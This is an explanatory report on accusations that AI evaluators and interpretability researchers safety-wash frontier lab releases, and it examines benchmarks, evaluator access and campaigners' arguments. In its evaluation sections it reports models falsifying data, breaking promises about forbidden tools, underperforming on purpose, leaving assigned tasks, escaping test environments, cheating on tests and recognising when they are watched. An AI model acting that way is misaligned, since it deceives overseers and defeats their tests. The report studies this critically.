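# Safety-washing charges against AI evaluators and interpretability researchers who work with frontier labs

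## Who tests AI models from outside, and who objects

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Over the past four years, a small number of outside organisations have begun testing these models professionally, often in the last days before release. Many of the testers took up this work because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, a view shared by the campaigners who object to it. The campaigners argue that outside tests, along with some of the safety research that the labs host or support, make dangerous releases look responsible. This is usually called safety-washing, which means making a product look safer than the evidence warrants by associating it with safety work. The testers answer that the work gets them access, information and some influence, and that the labs would carry on without them.

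OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows the kind of outside testing in dispute. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and reports tests by outsiders alongside its own. Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, helped check whether hidden instructions in outside material could hijack the model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested Astra, and the analyst firm Futurum Group summarised their mixed results in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The Institute found that Astra still stepped outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, including with simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the instructions spelled out the limits. Apollo found that Astra falsified data far less often than its predecessor.

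A critic would see a system card like that as cover for the lab. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI singles out Apollo, the UK institute and another tester, METR, and imagines what they would say if they were candid about their position: "In the meantime, we de facto help with their PR." The post is about the practice in general, not Astra. But the charge applies even when testers find problems, because an unflattering result in a system card still tells readers that outsiders examined the model, and the release still goes ahead.

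### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester does not necessarily have any say over the model's release.

Labs typically give outside testers access to a model through an API, a connection over which the tester's software sends prompts and receives outputs. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testing groups often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they hit before they can finish anything thorough. Testers also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

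The tester then runs a task suite, which is a set of problems or staged situations, and scores what the model does. Scoring capabilities can be fairly simple. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, another outside tester, gives Astra a success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with Sol's 85%, and 52% on evasion, compared with 51%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

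Tendencies are harder to test, because the tester has to build a situation in which the model could misbehave and see whether it does. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 giving auditors falsified measurements to escape a regulatory violation, and breaking explicit promises not to use a forbidden tool. GPT-5 showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals Apollo wrote into the model's instructions greatly affected its behavior.

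A good test of capability also involves trying hard to make the model succeed. A 2024 TIME report described how METR's staff searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, gave the model tools, and trained it further on skills it would need to copy itself across the internet. If the model still made no progress, METR felt fairly confident that it could not fend for itself once released. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the weakness of that inference central to its argument. Tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. METR itself expected to become less sure of its assessments as models improved, and its policy director told TIME that the tests were "not ready".

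Since then, another difficulty has grown, as models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators now have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave in real use. This probably hurts tests of tendencies most, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. A model that breaks into a network during a test has still shown that it can, even if it noticed the test. But capability tests can also mislead. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, is more hopeful. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal.

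The last step is to report the results. The lab often mentions them in its system card, sometimes with little detail on method, and some evaluators publish their own full account. METR published one for GPT-5 after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text.

### Why an evaluation is not an audit

An audit is stricter because the auditor examines something against a stated standard and has defined rights to see the evidence and report on it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces one tradition of independent inspection to a German brewery where a steam boiler exploded in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, and the system that grew out of it now covers vehicles and medical devices. Frontier AI has no equivalent of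 a boiler code, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the labs or what their reports must include.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It did that early work under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about deployment, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR acknowledges these limits but disagrees with the critics about whether work on such terms is worth doing. Its stated priority was to develop the science of evaluations and to build protocols that a government, a lab or another outside group could later use.

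OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows the practical effect of the missing powers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test whether the safeguards on the final version of the model worked. OpenAI said that its own external red-teaming campaigns, in which hired or invited attackers try to get past a model's safeguards, had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and it released the model. The institute tests with the lab's permission, so its unfinished check did not delay the release.

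### What interpretability researchers do

Evaluators mostly study a model's outputs, while interpretability researchers try to explain its behaviour by studying the computations inside it. A small example of interpretability research is *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct related to the problem of models recognising tests.

The researchers there used linear probes. A model produces long lists of numbers at each stage of processing a prompt. Researchers record one such list, x, for many prompts that they know to be tests and many that they know to resemble real use. They then fit a simple rule that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the prompt a test if the total passes a threshold (w·x + b > 0). If such a simple rule sorts the prompts correctly, the numbers probably already encoded the distinction.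 In Llama, the probes separated tests from real use. They also classified existing safety evaluations correctly, which suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial. The probes alone cannot show that the model acts on the difference.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama model, so interpretability researchers can study it without further permission from a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the internals of their leading models, so a researcher who wants to study those has to take a job at the lab or reach an agreement with it. In those cases, the argument about interpretability starts to resemble the one about testing.

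### The outside organisations

Beth Barnes founded the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, after three years at OpenAI. It was first called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. It initially studied whether a model could replicate itself, then autonomous action more broadly, and now also reviews the labs' own risk assessments. It has recently begun investigating incidents too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and Redwood Research documented how OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and that METR is investigating escapes from test environments by Anthropic's models.

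Apollo Research concentrates on deception, meaning whether a model would covertly work against the intentions of the people who built or deployed it. CNBC (2026) groups it with METR and Transluce among small evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", but doesn't give Apollo's own legal form. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose work includes examining other people's tests. It has agreed to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which are meant to show whether a model does what its makers intend.

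Goodfire, a company, is the only one of these groups whose main business is interpretability. It says its mission is to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The ControlAI adviser reads that as an admission that the firm works on making models more capable. A commenter under the same post called this unfair to Goodfire, but wished the firm did rather less of that sort of work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release with the labs' cooperation. It also develops its own methods, such as simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab and has the chance to sabotage safety research. Like the private groups, it calls itself independent and depends on the labs for access.

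### The critics and what they want

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a grassroots nonprofit that wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed. The group once put much of its effort into protests outside AI companies and now mostly helps constituents talk to their elected representatives. In mid-2026, Shapira interviewed her for his podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her objection there went well beyond testing. She said the people who do technical safety work either work for AI companies or need those companies' permission to look at the models at all, which she called "just utterly unacceptable". She had already called Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who left a grantmaker for Anthropic, a sellout.

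*I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* reproduces an exchange in which she told the developer of an evaluation project that scientific results could not replace advocacy. She argued that lawmakers and the public know too little about AI to grasp what findings imply, so findings have to come with recommendations and enforcement. Jim Babcock, another participant, replied that evaluations also help experts keep track of the current situation. Her claim that evaluations are of little use to advocates is milder than the charge that they shield the labs from criticism, and the two claims need different evidence.

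ControlAI tries to persuade lawmakers to ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, on the grounds that it could cause human extinction. The fullest version of the charge against evaluators is in a post by its adviser, who argues that their tests achieve little unless laws compel the labs to act on the results, that the tests shift the burden of proof onto the public, and that the testers are not independent. ControlAI as an organisation does not necessarily hold all of these views. The adviser also writes that the group has sometimes cited evaluators' studies in its own work.

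The other groups share the goal, but it is less clear that they make the same charge against evaluators. PauseAI, the international counterpart of PauseAI US, also campaigns for a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, spent years looking for a technical way to make superintelligence safe. It has since concluded that no such solution is likely soon and has turned to public education, and Elmore says that its highest goal is now the same treaty. Stop AI, a protest group known for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban. A person could support any of these demands without believing that evaluators do harm, and could be glad that METR is reading transcripts in the meantime.

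### Why the dispute grew in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026 this was mostly an argument among specialists; CNBC described the evaluators as having occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months before. After the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosures, OpenAI enlisted METR staff to help reconstruct what its agents had done. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of control, including an independent external "auditor or evaluator", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The wording treats the two roles as interchangeable, and the accord creates no new regulatory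 requirements. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A field of a few dozen organisations, in which a leading member has fewer than 50 full-time staff, had become one of the main safeguards the labs and the White House could cite. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that the labs appeared to be setting the terms of their own oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, speaking at the White House about the new layers of auditing, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, but critics think the evidence does not justify that confidence.

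## What counts as safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is. The standard example is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the planet. Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that the real aim of such appeals was often profit.

In July 2022 Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" as an AI counterpart to "greenwashing". His example of greenwashing was a small butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. He said Chevron spends little on maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment. As the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to overstate how much their projects helped it. He cited a new company that planned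 to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project did harm, but said he knew only what was on its website.

A few months later, "Beware safety-washing", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety a high priority, when that isn't true. Its examples included a company that features its safety team in the media but gives the team little power. The term is probably older than both posts. A commenter told Scholl that it was already common among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Scholl replied that he had searched for it before writing and hadn't found much.

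Scholl also thought that the hotel cards probably did the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared. So even in the original analogy, washing could involve useful work and honest people. People now use the word for three accusations: that a company misdescribes its own conduct, that it presents more capable models as safer ones, or that sincere work by outsiders gives the company credibility it hasn't earned. Campaigners and evaluators mainly argue about the third.

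### A company that misdescribes its own conduct

A prominent recent example is the "MisAnthropic" statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The statement argues that Anthropic has cultivated a responsible image more carefully than any other developer while racing towards superintelligence and weakening its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports another charge, that Anthropic used this reputation to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public.

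In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk as its models improve, and removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. That removal is easy to check. But a company can drop a promise openly, so a critic alleging safety-washing would also have to show that Anthropic kept benefiting from the old promise after dropping it.

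Other evidence is more mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin, a critic. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that hacking by its Claude models was best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, a claim it later walked back. Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that thezvi agrees were costly for Anthropic, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

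OpenAI faces a similar charge. In September the Associated Press reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used an Anthropic engineer's public resignation to highlight their own safety efforts, just when they needed money from new investors. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. All of these disputes concern a company's own statements, which a critic can compare with its actions without judging outside testers.

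### Capability gains presented as safety gains

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how easily a lab could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. They studied benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models. If bigger models automatically score better on a "safety" benchmark, a lab can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety.

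They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put every benchmark on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. Each model's position on that combination is its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

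Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight in the analysis. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match exactly, around 0% if they have no consistent relationship, and −100% if one reverses the other. The researchers treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In the table below, a higher score on any benchmark means a safer model.

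| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
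| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. But more capable models did worse on the sycophancy and weapons-knowledge benchmarks, so the results don't support the idea that models simply get safer as they become more capable.

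The way a researcher scores a test can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a share p of the answers that a model gives with confidence c are right, the score averages

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy, even if its confidence estimates are no better calibrated. Among the chat models tested, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A lab that compared two models by Brier score could therefore report better calibration when it had mostly improved accuracy.

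Ren and colleagues also found a real case of this kind of mistake. BBQ is meant to reveal social bias through ambiguous questions, and its designers added questions with clear answers for comparison. Performance on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

A high correlation doesn't show that capability causes the safety score to rise. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the paper, pointed out that newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation by itself. A co-author of the paper agreed that the figures weren't causal and depended on which models and capability benchmarks the team chose. A high correlation also doesn't make the property unimportant (people do want truthful models) or show that anyone meant to mislead.

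The companion post says the analysis focused on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, not on "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. METR's tests of autonomy and Irregular's tests of hacking look diagnostic, so the best-known paper on safetywashing is not much evidence against either group.

The models in the 2024 paper are now old, and later results are less clear-cut. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This matters in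 practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. However, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse too much, seemed to measure something other than capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to distrust any single correlation. The paper covers four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One, R-Judge, tests whether a model can read records of an agent's actions and say which were unsafe. Across nine models, success at recognising the harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge (85% in the notation above), but across 20 models the correlation fell to 0.16. R-Judge's headline score had a separate problem. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 real models,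 all of which could tell dangerous records from harmless ones to some extent.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that different benchmarks can produce contradictory rankings, and that more capable models misbehave more on several benchmarks. I think Ren's general warning has held up better than the individual numbers.

### Sincere work that lends unearned credibility

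Evaluators can be accused of safety-washing even when their benchmarks aren't misleading. An outside group can test a model honestly, and the lab can describe the results accurately, but the public can still be more reassured than the results justify.

Safety-washing doesn't have to be intentional. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes Liron Shapira, the podcaster who interviewed Holly Elmore. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned about alignment, but he still called the company a leading offender at "tractability washing". He reasoned that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The same reasoning could also apply to an evaluator whose involvement makes a release seem acceptable.

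Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for something similar within research. People tend to treat a paper as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, even if it could pass for ordinary capabilities research.

The legitimacy effect is the change in how acceptable a lab or release appears because outsiders took part. This effect can be proper. If a competent evaluator finds that a model is less dangerous than people feared, people should think better of the release. The effect becomes safety-washing only if it reassures people more than the findings warrant. The charge therefore can't be refuted by the evaluator's sincerity alone or proved by the lab's good publicity alone.

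### Four test cases

A lab that quotes a favourable report accurately is still safety-washing if the quotation makes readers more confident in a model's safety than the evaluator is. Apollo's finding that Astra falsified data far less often than its predecessor is good news, and OpenAI would be entitled to repeat it, but a reader might wrongly take it as reassurance about hacking too. Researchers could test for this by showing an announcement to two random groups, with the quotation removed for one of them, and asking both how likely they think particular harms are. Comparing the answers with the evaluator's own estimate would show whether the quotation brought readers closer to that estimate or made them overconfident.

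A lab that advertises its willingness to allow a critical report is harder to judge. It deserves some credit for candour, but disclosing a danger doesn't reduce it. David Robinson led the writing of the Astra system card, which the blogger thezvi considers full of alarming information for anyone who reads it properly (*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. It would help to know what changes a lab made after the criticism, such as a delay, a repair or a limit on access. A list of every outside report the lab had commissioned, including any it blocked, would also help, because a lab that permits one critical report and suppresses several others misleads people when it advertises the one.

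Dropped caveats are the easiest case to identify, because anyone can compare the announcement with the original evaluation. According to a heading in Thezvi's October post, METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. An announcement that mentioned only the low risk would be true, but it would leave out a reason to doubt that conclusion. The evaluator could say whether the missing caveat changes what a reader should believe. Mondaq's *AI-washing Legal Risk*, a British legal commentary on exaggerated claims about AI products, treats failure to disclose a known weakness as a serious form of misrepresentation in its own right.

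It also matters who left out the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's internal tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A journalist who repeated only the percentages would mislead readers, but OpenAI would be responsible only if it had encouraged the omission.

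Finally, a lab might release a model alongside a sound research paper that has no bearing on it. The probing experiment on Llama described earlier is reasonable research, but customers would learn nothing from it about a different model unless someone had repeated the experiment on that model. One could ask whether the researchers applied their method to the released model, and whether any result would have delayed the release. If the answer to both is no, the paper shouldn't count as evidence that the release is safe. The fault is in the lab presenting the paper as relevant, not in the paper itself, since most good research has no bearing on the next product.

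Some researchers have tried to prevent this confusion by including a questionnaire in their papers that explains how the work would reduce catastrophic risk. A sceptic objected that this would encourage people to invent a connection to safety. A defender replied that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to attack. Both seem right to me, and the questionnaire's value probably depends on how well people check the answers.

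### No agreed measure of safety

A commenter on "Beware safety-washing" raised a more basic objection, that investigators can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody agrees on the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter worried that people would use "safety-washing" as a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view. For example, a researcher who takes the dangers of AI seriously but finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy might work on biased or harmful outputs. That researcher is trying to make AI safer, but someone who thinks only extinction matters could still accuse them of safety-washing. The post's author accepted the concern, but doubted that the right approach to climate change was so clear either. One modest remedy is to say "existential safety" when that is what one means.

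The benchmark research gives this objection some support. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. They caution that the tests may not be at fault, because what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) likewise notes that definitions of safety vary between cultures and over time.

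Still, people can identify overstated evidence without agreeing on how safe a model should be. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already does something similar with exaggerated claims about what AI products can do. It began more than a dozen such cases last year, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). In these cases, regulators ask whether the company can substantiate its claim, and they don't need a complete theory of good AI to do so. Similarly, if a lab said that outsiders had confirmed the safeguards on its final model when they had tested only an earlier version, the claim would be false under any definition of safety.

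This reply works well for dropped caveats and for quotations that overstate a report's findings. It doesn't help when everyone describes the evidence accurately and still disagrees about whether to release the model. That disagreement is about the burden of proof, meaning whether the developer must show that a release is safe or others must show that it is dangerous.

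## The charge that outside testing makes risky releases look acceptable

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, wrote the post against evaluators. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he grew worried about catastrophic risks after using GPT-3, and in 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. Alfour (2026) complained in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most AI policy organisations worry about respectability when they should be telling people about extinction. His post against evaluators cites that article, which came out on 21 February 2026, so the post is probably more recent.

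The essay criticises evaluators from several directions. Its case that they do harm, and don't merely waste effort, needs four premises:

1. Lawmakers, journalists and the public read outside testing as reassurance.
2. That reassurance makes risky releases or weak regulation more likely.
3. Evaluators cannot stop a release, whatever they find.
4. The harm exceeds the value of what evaluators learn.

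A person can accept the third premise, that evaluators are powerless, and still reject the first, that their tests reassure people. If that person is right, the evaluators are wasting their time but aren't protecting the labs.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US seems closer to that position, at least in her remarks about the developer's evaluation project. She said she could see no safety benefit in it. She recalled that people had once hoped alarming results would shock lawmakers into action, or give the safety movement credibility without the work of building public support. In *Low effort podcast #3*, Elmore (2026) released her side of a March 2025 academic interview about evaluations, as context for what she called her "scathing twitter takes". Her objection therefore predates the labs' pledges of autumn 2026.

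### Whether outside tests reassure people

Alfour's evidence for the first premise is his own experience. He says people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. He helped design ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers, so his impression deserves some weight. But he also has a rival project to promote, and his essay ends by suggesting that people who fund evaluations consider ControlAI instead.

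METR provided less partisan evidence in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It acknowledged "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor or planned to become one, and said it had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Some people had therefore credited METR with a role it didn't have, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were reassured, since a reader could wrongly believe that METR had audited GPT-4 and still think the model was dangerous.

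The vocabulary around testing may encourage such mistakes. In *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) examine how people use the language of technical standards to talk about AI evaluation. They say that one use of this language is to legitimize governance proposals, and argue that it can obscure important policy decisions. Alfour complains that evaluators' websites display the labs as "partners", and METR does list its pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon under the heading "Partnerships". METR also says on its site that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but a casual visitor might remember the labs' logos better than this policy.

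People who want more outside testing also expect it to raise trust. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) propose licensed organisations that would check the labs' safety measures. They hope these checks could become "a trusted signal", as financial audits became a mark of corporate credibility. Alfour fears that effect. He thinks today's informal tests already earn some of the same trust, whereas Freedman and Hadfield's signal would come from a licensed body judging a company's whole safety framework.

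Other evidence suggests that many readers don't feel reassured. METR's best-known result is a chart of "time horizons", the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author wrote one of the tasks in METR's test suite, collects reactions to the chart. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that optimists used it to argue that human-level AI was close, while worried readers took it as a sign of approaching disaster. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was this one. The chart excited these investors about capability rather than reassuring them about safety, and that excitement may be just as useful to a lab.

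When OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht described the same incentive in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. A finding that a model can scheme or hack also implies that the model is impressive, so a developer can gain from allowing somewhat frightening results and featuring them in a system card. Leicht also thought such results tend to confirm what readers already believe. Readers who fear scheming see that the model schemed, while those who don't see that the tester's prompt invited it. If he is right, a test could have little average effect on public confidence even if it moves particular groups a long way in opposite directions.

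The evaluators' own caveats are often clear. The UK AI Security Institute states that its evaluations aren't comprehensive assessments of safety and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". METR sometimes gives a reassuring verdict, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A commenter under *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes its conclusion that "if trends hold, further development would pose low risk for these threat models". The conclusion covers only certain kinds of danger, over the following six months, on an aggressive extrapolation of the time-horizon trend. Shortening it to "METR finds low risk" drops all three limits. But the same commenter notes that METR could not give a time horizon for the later GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much, and that METR asked for deeper access. Since METR publishes both kinds of result, labs can't count on it for reassurance.

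Another commenter on Alfour's essay thinks that even accurate reassurance can do harm. Suppose an evaluator tells a politician who knows little about AI that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe. The politician relaxes, and two years later wishes that somebody had pushed harder. On this view, it would be more cooperative to share the facts that make people take the danger seriously. The commenter admits that this reasoning is a poor basis for decisions. People would also soon stop believing warnings from evaluators who were known to withhold reassuring results.

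The first premise is plausible for people who know only that an outsider tested the model, but doubtful for those who read the findings. The evidence above is mostly anecdotal, and the randomised experiment described earlier would test the premise much better.

### Silence about extinction

Alfour offers two mechanisms for the second premise. The first is the evaluators' silence, which he measured by searching Google for the word "extinction" on their websites. He got no results for the UK institute, one for Apollo and two for METR.

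The counts show that these groups avoid the word, but they are weaker evidence that the groups hide the subject. METR's published mission refers to catastrophic risks from autonomous AI, and METR says that people need to be able to determine whether a system carries a significant risk of "a global catastrophe". In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) told a conference of effective altruists, who needed little persuading, that she considered evaluations a promising way to reduce existential risk, which includes extinction. A minister who saw only the UK institute's website could miss the concern.

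This mechanism is in some tension with Alfour's own account of politics. In *The Spectre*, he says that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk. People who have never heard of a danger are unlikely to draw conclusions from METR's failure to mention it. The mechanism is more plausible for a smaller group, such as officials, journalists and legislative staff who follow AI and know who the evaluators are. They have some influence over laws, so the effect could still matter.

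ControlAI's results also suggest that the silence isn't very hard to overcome. Alfour reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. He takes this as proof that experts were wrong to call the topic too extreme for politicians. It may also be evidence that evaluators weren't much of an obstacle. But a lawmaker risks much less by signing on to a campaign than by voting for a ban, and the figures come from the campaign itself.

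### Competition for money and people

The other mechanism Alfour alleges is that work on evaluations has diverted attention and resources from campaigns for binding rules. The main dispute about this concerns the period after 2023, when many people in AI safety put their hopes in "if-then commitments". In these, a lab promises to have certain protections in place or stop if tests show that its models have a certain dangerous capability.

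Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make labs move urgently on protections. If a company had written that a model would be unsafe without them, it would be embarrassed to fall short, even if nobody could enforce the promise.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion under the post that evaluators were supposed to provide the "ifs" and people in companies and governments the "thens", and that neither had materialised. He estimated that roughly 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans of this kind, when it could have gone into telling policymakers directly that AI progress was too fast. He had first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was organised around its scaling policy, but lowered the share to about 15–20% after an objection, so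 his 60% is probably a rough impression too.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, replied that METR had taken few people from other safety work. By her count, only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant then listed 14 staff members with earlier ties to the field. Barnes answered that many of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time contractors, but conceded that she had overstated the point at first. She added that Anthropic had absorbed far more experienced safety researchers than METR had, and her critics agreed.

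But Barnes was counting technical researchers. Habryka and the participant with the list said they cared more about generalists, entrepreneurs and communicators, who could have built a political campaign. Her figures don't show how many of those people METR hired. However, an early interest in AI safety doesn't show that someone would have become a campaigner. The participant guessed only that such people would have found "another related project", which could easily have been another technical one. The same doubt applies to funding. *What’s the deal with evals*, a forum post, notes that funders seem especially taken with evaluations, but a funder who likes measurement might not have paid for lobbying instead.

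The diversion also matters less if campaigning would have failed. A defender of conditional policies told Habryka that there had been roughly no appetite for slowing AI down immediately, and noticeably more for rules built around tests and protections. He said California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice had elements of the second approach. Habryka answered that the proposals with real momentum owed little to evaluations. His examples were calls to halt the construction of data centres and SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and it would also have required yearly outside audits, so it relied partly on assessors. Neither persuaded the other, partly because Habryka was counting efforts to slow AI down and the defender was counting changes in what companies must do.

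### Whether lawmakers need working tests first

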